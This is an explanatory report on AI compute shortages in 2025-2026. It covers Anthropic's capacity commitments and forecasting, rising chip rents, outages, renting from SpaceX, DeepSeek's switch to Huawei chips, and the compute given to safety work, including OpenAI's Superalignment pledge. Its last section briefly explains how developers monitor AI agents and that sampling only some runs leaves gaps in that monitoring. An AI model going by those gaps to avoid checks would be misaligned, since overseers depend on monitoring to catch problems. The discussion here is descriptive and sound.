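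Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential prospectus. Anthropic owes about 80% of that, or roughly $414 billion, regardless of whether it uses the capacity or can cancel. MarketWatch later estimated the total at up to $807 billion, which includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave at any time.

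The rule also assumes that the whole order arrives on time, which it may not. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that if data centres open late, Anthropic can't serve its customers, and if they open on time but demand is weak, it pays for idle computers. Ordering extra to allow for delays makes weak demand more expensive.

A developer can reduce these risks by ordering in stages. Rao describes Anthropic's contracts as a "layer cake" of capacity that starts at different times, so the company can decide on later capacity when it knows more about demand. Anthropic can also use Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips for the same kinds of work.

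An option would give the developer even more freedom by letting it pay a small fee now for the right to buy capacity later. Suppose the invented developer could reserve a gigawatt for $2 billion and pay the remaining $12 billion only if it needed the capacity. It should then order only about 2.5 GW outright, the amount it has at least an 83% chance of needing, and reserve another 4.9 GW to cover demand up to the 89th percentile.

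Suppliers have little reason to sell options this cheaply when other customers will sign firm contracts. Rao says Anthropic builds flexibility into its deals, but it has to pay 80% regardless, which suggests that flexibility is limited. Its agreement with Amazon alone commits it to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

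### How wrong was Anthropic's forecast?

At a developer conference in May 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualized basis, and that this was why the company had "had difficulties with compute" (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic had planned for anything from a little growth to tenfold growth, according to the longer quotation in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*.

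At the end of March, demand was about 1.7 times as high as in Anthropic's most optimistic scenario. It had tripled in a quarter, a rate of 80-fold a year, while the scenario's tenfold yearly growth would have multiplied it by 1.8. VentureBeat writes that growth exceeded Anthropic's forecasts "by a factor of eight", which overstates the error because it compares yearly rates when only a quarter had passed.

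Measured in time, the error was about three months. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion around the start of April, a level it would have reached in early July with steady tenfold annual growth. Anthropic couldn't bring its capacity forward to match. Rao said that the compute arriving in a given quarter may follow a schedule set 12 months before. On that timing, compute for spring 2026 would have been scheduled in spring 2025, when annualized revenue was somewhere between the $1 billion of December 2024 and the $9 billion of December 2025.

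Anthropic had also chosen to accept some risk of a shortage. Amodei told Patel in February that the company had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for the full tenfold growth. The spring shortage therefore resulted partly from the company's effort to protect itself from bankruptcy.

Growth then slowed sharply. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, according to Zvi. At that pace, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year, less than half the rate at the top of Anthropic's range. A planner who had projected the first quarter's growth forward would have ordered far too much. Zvi attributes part of the slowdown to stronger competition from OpenAI and to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models.

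Revenue is an imperfect measure of demand because a developer that is short of chips can sell only as much as it can serve, which may be less than customers want. A planner who bases the next order on those sales may underestimate demand and cause another shortage. Counting rejected requests and customers who reach their usage limits would help correct the estimate, although people who expect limits may ask for more than they need.

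### Which warning signs appear first?

Some signs of a shortage appear early enough for a developer to order more capacity, but others appear only when customers are already affected. The times in this table are approximate.

| Sign | Notice before chips run short | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers promise less than customers ordered, or memory contract prices rise | a year or more | Customers may have ordered twice, and suppliers gain from fears of scarcity |
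| A data centre's power-on date slips | months to more than a year | The original date may never have been realistic |
| Rental prices rise and contracts get longer | weeks to months | Short-term rentals are a small part of the market |
| Outages and usage limits | none | Software faults can look like a lack of chips |

When a supplier can't meet all its orders, it allocates a share of its output to each customer. Memory makers negotiate volumes well ahead, so a chip designer can learn that it will get too little memory long before finished chips run short. A developer that rents its chips may learn of the shortage only when its cloud provider offers less capacity than it asked for. SK Hynix's claim to be sold out through 2029 is an early sign of a memory shortage for runs planned in 2027 and 2028.

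Contract prices are often better evidence of a coming shortage than a supplier's public statements, because buyers have agreed to pay them. But a price rise doesn't always mean fewer chips. If a chip designer pays twice as much for memory but gets all it ordered, the developer's chips will cost more but may still arrive on time.

A planner can spot a delay in power by comparing the date of each construction step, such as the delivery of transformers, with the training run's start date.

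The developer also has its own usage data. If demand and capacity each grow at a steady rate, the time until they meet is:

months left = ln(capacity / peak use) / ln(growth in demand / growth in capacity)

Suppose customers use 70% of a developer's capacity at the busiest hour, and that capacity grows 5% a month. If demand grows tenfold a year, or 21% a month, the developer will run out of chips in 2.5 months. If demand grows 80-fold a year, or 44% a month, it will run out in about five weeks. A developer that waits for its spare capacity to shrink will therefore notice the shortfall far too late to build more.

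### What happened in spring 2026?

Rental contracts changed before most of the visible problems began. In late 2025, CoreWeave, a large cloud company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to sign for at least three years, up from one, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times.

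CoreWeave's requirement that customers sign three-year contracts shows that chips were scarce at the time, since customers with good alternatives could have refused, but it doesn't show that CoreWeave expected the scarcity to last. A company that was sure rental prices would keep rising might prefer short contracts, whereas a long contract protects it if prices later fall. Long contracts also provide guaranteed income, which lenders like borrowers to have.

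By April 2026, renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for an hour cost $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier. At those rates, the cost of renting 10,000 of them for 120 days would rise from $79 million to $118 million. These are spot prices, which apply to chips rented at short notice, so a large developer with long contracts would not have seen its whole bill rise by 48%. The prices come from Ornn, which also creates financial products based on chip prices.

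Rents rose across Nvidia's entire product line. Older chips normally lose value as newer ones arrive, so this broad rise is better evidence of a general shortage than a rise in Blackwell rents alone. Demand was also growing quickly. OpenAI's programming interface, which businesses use to build its models into their own software, went from processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March.

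Outages became common at Anthropic from mid-February. Claude's API was working 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for about 23 hours. The 99.99% that software companies typically promise would allow only 13 minutes. Retool, a software company, moved its AI agent to an OpenAI model because of the outages, although its founder preferred Anthropic's. The shortage cost in the newsvendor rule would have to include lost customers like Retool, some of whom may never return.

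Some of these problems had causes other than a lack of chips. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic traced several weeks of poor performance in Claude Code, its programming tool, to three software bugs. Rapid growth can also overload parts of a service that don't run on AI chips, such as the login system.

Usage limits at busy hours are better evidence of a chip shortage. In late March, Anthropic reduced how much customers could use Claude between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. It also temporarily doubled usage allowances outside peak hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Shifting use to other hours helps a company that has too few chips in the morning and enough at night, but it would make little sense as a response to bugs.

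Other companies were limiting usage too. Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas in March, and GitHub announced new limits for its Copilot assistant on 10 April. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she was spending a lot of time looking for last-minute compute, and the company closed its video app Sora partly to free up chips. Anthropic's forecasting error alone is unlikely to explain a shortage across so many firms.

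CoreWeave's new terms gave developers perhaps three or four months' notice of the peak-hour limits in March. That was enough time to rent chips or prepare quotas, but not to order capacity with a lead time of 12 to 18 months. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Journal that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026.

### How would a developer notice a shortage of data?

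The first sign of a text shortage would probably be a rise in duplication. Developers compare newly collected documents with those they already have and remove close copies. Suppose copies make up 30% of a 10-trillion-token collection one year and 60% the next. The same amount of collecting then yields 4 trillion new tokens instead of 7 trillion. Better software for finding copies could also raise the measured share, so the developer should run the same software on both collections.

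New text can be unique and still teach a model very little. A developer can measure its value by training three small models that differ only in part of their training text. One gets newly collected text, another gets the same number of repeated tokens from the old collection, and the third gets old text the developer had set aside. If the new text helps no more than the repeats, collecting more of it is probably a waste of money.

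Planners need the third model because extra text helps less as a dataset grows, even when the text is just as good. A planner who only compared this year's gain with last year's could mistake this normal decline for a shortage. The test also has to repeat text about as often as the planned run will. If a small model uses only a tiny sample of a huge collection, it may never train on the same page twice, and the test would not reveal the shortage.

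For reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent of a rental price is the price of an expert-written task. A developer would need to track the price per accepted task, at a fixed difficulty and with the same checks. Otherwise, the average price may rise only because the model has improved and the developer is ordering harder tasks. Longer delivery times and a growing share of rejected tasks would also suggest that suppliers are running out of qualified people. If the developer pays for rejected work and the price per submitted task stays the same, a rise in the rejection rate from 20% to 50% makes each accepted task cost 60% more.

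Developers disclose very little about how they plan orders or notice shortfalls. Outsiders don't know the sizes of the largest developers' training sets, so they can't calculate how much of the text is repeated or how much each addition helped. Information about compute is better but incomplete. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic gives its total spending on compute in its public filing but withholds the combined value of its future commitments. Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't explain how it divides compute between training, research and customers. Public evidence on the prices of expert tasks is too scattered to show whether they are rising.

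## What do developers do when the computing power does not arrive?

A developer whose chips come late can train for longer, train a smaller model or look for computing power elsewhere. If 30% of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents for the hypothetical run of 5e27 FLOP are missing on the first day, the other 840,000 would take about 171 days to finish instead of 120. If the developer stops after 120 days, the run reaches 3.5e27 FLOP. The developer can also add the missing chips during the run. If they join on day 60, the run ends on day 138.

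### How much does the smaller run give up?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the run, because nobody can predict text perfectly. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives a loss of 1.754 for the full run and 1.757 for the smaller one, a difference of 0.2%. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found problems with the original fit, and their corrected version gives a difference of 0.1%. Both percentages are extrapolations, since the full run is almost 10,000 times larger than the largest in the 2022 study.

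The loss seems more serious when converted into time. Another group at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer that trains with 30% less compute falls about four months behind. Waiting to finish the full run delays it by only 51 days, which looks better on this measure, but also occupies 840,000 H100-equivalents for those 51 days. That is about a billion chip-hours, worth $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion at the rents used earlier.

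Developers may refuse both choices. A competitor can release a better model during the 51 days, and customers can leave at any time. The run's methods also get older. If the eight-month estimate is right, a rival using methods 51 days newer needs about 14% less compute for the same result.

Small differences in loss can also matter a lot on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake in 36% of attempts, but at 97.5% per step this falls to 28%. A developer that has promised customers a certain score on such tasks could miss it with a model that is barely worse at predicting text. The scaling law doesn't show how much a 0.2% rise in loss would lower the success rate per step, so the developer has to estimate that from smaller models.

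### Closing a product to free its chips

A developer short of chips may be able to free some from its own products. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Decoder reports that the app and website were to close on 26 April and the programming interface in September. OpenAI therefore needed about one month to withdraw the app and website and about six to withdraw the interface, even though the decision was entirely its own.

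The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI closed Sora because it wanted the compute for programming and business products based on a new model, code-named Spud. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Boing Boing attributes the closure to Sora's poor prospects of ever making a profit, as its users were losing interest. The two explanations are compatible, because a developer short of chips will first consider cutting a product that uses a lot of them and earns little.

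The closure also reportedly lost OpenAI a $1 billion investment from Disney, which had licensed its characters to Sora, according to Information Age's *OpenAI shutting down Sora video generator*. OpenAI kept the research team, which now works on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. It isn't publicly known how many chips the closure freed, or how many of them went to training.

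A developer can also free chips by charging more at busy times. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised the peak price of a million V4-Pro output tokens from 6 yuan to 27, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). The off-peak price is half that, still more than double the old price. DeepSeek (2026) presented the change as a way for customers to schedule work more flexibly. If customers move work to the night, DeepSeek needs fewer chips for its busiest hours. But a training run needs the same chips around the clock, so it benefits less when customers move work to the night than when they use fewer tokens overall.

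### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic got much of its extra capacity from a rival, xAI, which SpaceX had bought earlier in 2026. In May, two months after it cut customers' usage at busy hours, Anthropic leased xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of the newer Colossus 2. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity was being connected, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

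Capacity on this scale would roughly cover the hypothetical run's shortfall of 360,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000. Four months of this capacity would cost $5 billion, as much as the low estimate for all the chips in the run.

However, either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back in the middle of a 120-day run. Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term in case it needed the chips, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). By his account, the guaranteed period ended around November 2026.

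The risk of losing rented chips is easier to accept for inference, because the developer can bring back usage limits if it loses them. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that the Colossus capacity was for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Rented chips can still help a training run if the developer moves customers onto them and keeps its own chips for training.

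SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 partly because xAI was moving its own training to Colossus 2. SpaceX may also have given up less useful computing power than the data centre's size suggests. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh cites reports that xAI's training there reached only 11% utilisation, compared with more than 40% at other developers. This doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle. But a tenant that can get nearly four times as much work from the same chips can afford to pay more for them than they are worth to their owner.

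Even Google, which has a large fleet of chips, agreed to rent at least 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. Google called the deal "bridge capacity" for its business customers, whose demand had exceeded its expectations.

Google pays about $11.50 per chip-hour if SpaceX supplies only the minimum number of chips, and less if it supplies more. The $11.50 rate is nearly three times the April 2026 spot price of a Blackwell chip. Google negotiated protection against late delivery, and can cancel or pay proportionally less if SpaceX provides too few chips. According to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026), either company can leave the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027. The headline total of about $30 billion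 therefore assumes that neither does. Musk said in November that Google wanted still more capacity, but he has an interest in saying so because his company is selling it.

### What does it cost to change chips?

A developer that can't get Nvidia chips may be able to get Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's processors. It first has to port its software, or adapt it to the new chip. The hardest part is usually adapting the kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers tune a kernel to one chip's memory and circuits, so it may run slowly on another chip or not at all. They also have to adapt the code that passes data between chips, then check that the model learns as well as before.

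No developer has published the full cost of this porting work. In the invented run, if porting takes 60 days and the developer waits for it before starting, the run ends after 180 days, compared with 171 days on the 840,000 chips the developer already had. Porting during a shortage therefore helps such a run only if it takes less than 51 days or if the new chips can join partway through. Training one model on two kinds of chip at once is difficult because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones and small differences in arithmetic can add up. It is often simpler to serve customers on the new chips and train on the old ones.

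Porting software to new chips may be getting faster. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, said AI coding tools were cutting the time needed to make software run well on new hardware "from months to weeks," according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. He was speaking about hardware in general, and a kernel that works for inference may still fail during a training run that lasts months.

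Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, so it can buy from whichever supplier has capacity, but it has more software to maintain. In September 2025 Anthropic said that three overlapping bugs had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One was a faulty setting on its TPU servers that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another was in Google's compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for TPUs.

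Chips take time to arrive even when the software is ready. According to Epoch AI, lenders will pay for Anthropic's lease of more than 1 GW of TPU systems in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

Suppliers sometimes help pay for a switch to their chips. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use 6 GW of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if the project meets certain targets. AMD probably wouldn't have offered so much if large developers could switch chips easily.

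### DeepSeek's failed switch to Huawei

The best-known failure of a replacement chip happened in China. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to Chinese companies, so DeepSeek can't simply order more. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers, but the team could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training, used Huawei's for inference, and delayed R2's release.

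Many outlets reported DeepSeek's model delay, but their accounts trace back to the Financial Times and its three unnamed sources, as insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) shows. These articles therefore do not independently confirm the delay.

The technical explanation is plausible. Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, which quotes The Register, lists unstable chips, slow connections between them and immature software. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that some Western analysts had also criticised the stability and connections of Huawei's Ascend chips. These faults matter much more in training than in inference. If one server fails during inference, the developer loses a few requests, but in a training run thousands of chips may have to stop and return to the last saved copy of the model. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B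 stopped about once every 2.8 hours. If the hardware had failed ten times as often, the run would have stopped about every 17 minutes.

Raw speed was probably a smaller problem. DeepSeek's researchers judged that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A developer could make up for that with two-thirds more chips, but adding chips also leads to more failures, which makes an unstable cluster harder to use.

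### Which chips trained DeepSeek's V4?

In February 2026, before V4 came out, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The claim is hard to assess because it comes from one unnamed official in a government that had accused Chinese companies of breaking its rules. When an earlier report said that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips, Nvidia said it had no evidence of the data centres described (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*).

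DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April in two versions, Pro and the smaller Flash. Huawei said its chips had done part of Flash's training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips in the past, but has not said whether export rules covered them. Huawei's limited claim gives some support to the Financial Times story, because Huawei would have had good reason to announce it if Ascend chips had trained all of V4.

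*DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's technical paper, describes testing a technique on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The technique lets chips exchange data while they compute, so slow connections delay them less. It made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines without it. This shows that DeepSeek had done serious engineering work on Ascend, but the speeds are for running models, including to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, so they don't show that Ascend can pretrain a large model.

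Huawei's chips have since done more of the work. In June a team that included Huawei said it had completed V4-Pro's post-training, the stage after pretraining, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The Shenzhen government published the claim in a social media post, which Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. The team updated all of the model's parameters, which is harder than adjusting a few. But Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16 times as many chips, so the project provides little evidence of whether Huawei's chips can sustain a full pretraining run.

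On 30 September DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in six of its software libraries, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the two companies need each other, because DeepSeek can't buy enough compute and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove that its chips work. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or perhaps 2027.

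Industry sources cited by a Chinese newspaper say DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names a newer chip, the Ascend 950, and says the training could happen in 2027. The plan is weak evidence that the problems are solved, since DeepSeek reportedly had a similar plan for R2.

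DeepSeek is still short of compute. In April it blamed limited high-end capacity for V4-Pro's price, which was up to 12 times Flash's, and said the price could fall sharply once Huawei delivered Ascend 950 systems in large numbers in the second half of 2026. Prices rose in August instead. DeepSeek could recover from the R2 failure because it still had its Nvidia chips. A developer that gave up its old chips before testing the new ones would have had to wait much longer.

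### Splitting a run between sites

Sometimes a developer has enough chips, but in different places. It can still train one model across several sites by processing part of each batch of text at each site and then combining the resulting updates to the model's parameters. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, in several data centres.

The data each site has to send depends on the number of parameters:

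bandwidth = parameters × bytes per correction / seconds per batch

The model in the hypothetical run has 6.5 trillion parameters. At two bytes for each parameter's correction, each of the two sites must send about 13 terabytes per batch. With 60 million tokens in a batch, the run needs 2.15 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds. The link must therefore carry about 22 terabits per second in each direction, even if the sites send data continuously. One pair of modern long-distance optical fibres can carry roughly this much. A developer without a suitable link may need months to lease fibre and install the equipment at each end.

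Training a mixture-of-experts model across several sites takes more bandwidth than training a dense model with the same amount of arithmetic, because the sites have to exchange updates for every parameter, including those the model doesn't use on a given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 33 times as many parameters in total as it uses per token.

Sites can also exchange corrections less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. It reduced communication 500-fold with little loss of quality, which would bring the hypothetical run's requirement down to about 44 gigabits per second. But their models had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up, used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on three continents.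 The hypothetical run's model is 650 times as large, so a developer planning a run of that size would be safer paying for the fibre.

### Less pretraining and more practice

A developer can also shorten pretraining and put more effort into reinforcement learning. This probably explains why GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though OpenAI doesn't publish the figures.

Epoch AI explained in 2025 why developers chose to expand the training that follows pretraining. They had previously spent only about a hundredth as much compute on this later training as on pretraining, so they could scale it up with little extra compute. If pretraining takes 100 units and later training takes 1, ten times as much pretraining adds 900 units, while ten times as much later training adds 9. New methods for training models to reason had made those 9 units unusually valuable. OpenAI could have applied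 the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more compute and more time for experiments, while competitors were releasing new models quickly.

GPT-5 is therefore not a clear case of a developer training less because its chips failed to arrive. OpenAI's fleet was growing fast, and the decision probably had as much to do with time as with chips. Epoch AI also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Once later training uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in later training would add greatly to the total.

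Replacing some pretraining with reinforcement learning could still help a developer that is short of chips, though it saves less chip time than the FLOP count suggests. If the developer of the hypothetical run stops pretraining at 3.5e27 FLOP and adds 1e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the added training takes the 840,000 chips about two weeks at 10% utilisation instead of 40%. The developer also needs enough well-checked tasks, and may not have enough experts to prepare them.

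### Comparing the responses

The times and costs below come from the cases and calculations above. They would differ for other developers.

| Response | Time before it helps | Main cost | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | run ends 51 days late | a billion chip-hours unavailable for other work | a lead over rivals, newer methods |
| Train a smaller model | none | none; saves a billion chip-hours | the equivalent of about four months of better methods |
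| Close a product | one to six months | lost sales and partners | the product and its users |
| Rent from a rival | one to two months | about $1 billion a month | control, since the owner can reclaim the chips |
| Change chip type | weeks to more than a year | porting and testing | reliability at first |
| Split the run between sites | short if the fibre exists, otherwise months | fibre and network equipment | some speed, simpler operation |
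| Shift to reinforcement learning | months if tasks are lacking | expert-made tasks, inefficient use of chips | some of the benefit of pretraining |

A developer with little warning will probably have to choose between a late run, a smaller one and rented chips. Porting code to other types of chip and linking data centres with fibre are much more useful if the developer has paid for them before the shortage begins. Renting becomes less dependable when every developer is short at once, because a lease only moves existing chips from one company to another. A developer can still close a product to free its chips, or train a smaller model, since neither requires a competitor with spare chips.

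## Does safety work lose out when computing power is scarce?

Safety work uses the same chips as training models and serving customers, so a developer that runs short of chips has to decide how much safety work to keep. Some kinds are much easier to cut than others because they can be postponed for months without delaying a release or losing a customer.

### What safety work needs chips for

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, needs chips because researchers test their ideas by training and running models. For example, they may train a model to misbehave and then check whether their methods detect the misbehavior. No product depends on the results in the short term, so a manager can refuse a request for chips without any visible loss.

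Testing a model before release takes little computing power in total, but it needs many chips at once to finish quickly. Suppose testers give a new model 1,000 tasks, with 50 attempts at each, and every attempt occupies an eight-chip server for an hour. The tests take 400,000 chip-hours, about 0.01% of what the hypothetical run of 5e27 FLOP uses. They would take 40 hours on 10,000 chips, or 17 days on 1,000. If training ends late and the release date stays the same, the testers have less time.

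Monitoring means checking what AI agents do, usually with another model, so that people can intervene. It takes more computing power as agents do more work, and it uses inference chips that could serve paying customers. A developer can save chips by checking only a sample of the work. Anthropic did this with most of its evaluations until the summer of 2026 and reviewed the sampled records only afterwards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer that checks a random 5% of runs has a 95% chance of missing a serious problem that occurs in only one run.

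Outside researchers have no claim on a developer's chips, so they have to rent their own, win a grant or ask the developer for access. This makes them vulnerable to rent increases. In early 2026, the rent for a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour, which cut the chip time a $1 million grant could buy from 364,000 hours to 245,000.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known dispute over compute for safety began with OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. OpenAI announced a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

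The plan depended on a lot of compute. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that team member Leopold Aschenbrenner later called the promise a key part of recruiting many people to OpenAI.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing six people familiar with its work.

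According to Kahn's sources, the team got its chips from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

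The sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for their OpenAI shares, which the company's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former employees who criticised it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike made part of the complaint publicly, writing that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

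Five sources said the team found it harder to get compute after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only person influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the team had struggled to get compute from the beginning.

### How much compute did OpenAI promise?

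OpenAI's wording could mean very different amounts of computing power. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. News outlets also interpreted the pledge differently: The Decoder described it as 20% of "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy.

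The difference matters because OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. The table assumes fourfold growth in every year from July 2023 and shows the share of OpenAI's compute that would go to the problem under each reading.

| Reading of the promise | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
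| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

By the fourth year, the most generous reading gives about 250 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "secured to date" support one of the first three readings, in which the amount of compute is fixed and becomes a smaller share of the fleet.

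Even a fixed amount of compute would have been a lot for a small team. If the fleet grew at the same rate in 2023, it had around 50,000 H100-equivalents that July. A fifth of that is 10,000, or 400 for each of the 25 researchers. By the end of 2025, the same 10,000 would have been only 0.6% of the fleet. They would also have been enough for fewer experiments on the newest models, because larger models take more compute to train and run.

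The word "secured" is also unclear. If OpenAI had 50,000 H100-equivalents running and contracts for another 100,000, a fifth of its secured compute would be 30,000 H100-equivalents if the contracts count and 10,000 if they don't.

OpenAI also promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to one team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted other teams' compute towards the 20%. This makes it harder to prove that OpenAI broke the promise, but it doesn't explain why managers kept refusing requests from the team that OpenAI had called its main research bet.

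### What came out in court

More evidence emerged in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. She testified that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra.

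OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team at the end of 2024, and she left because she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted. Piedmont Exedra says the Superalignment team also ended in late 2024, but reports from May 2024 show that OpenAI had already disbanded it.

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products takes a lot of computing power, but she said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony supports the view that OpenAI's priorities had changed, but it includes no figures for how much compute any safety team asked for or received.

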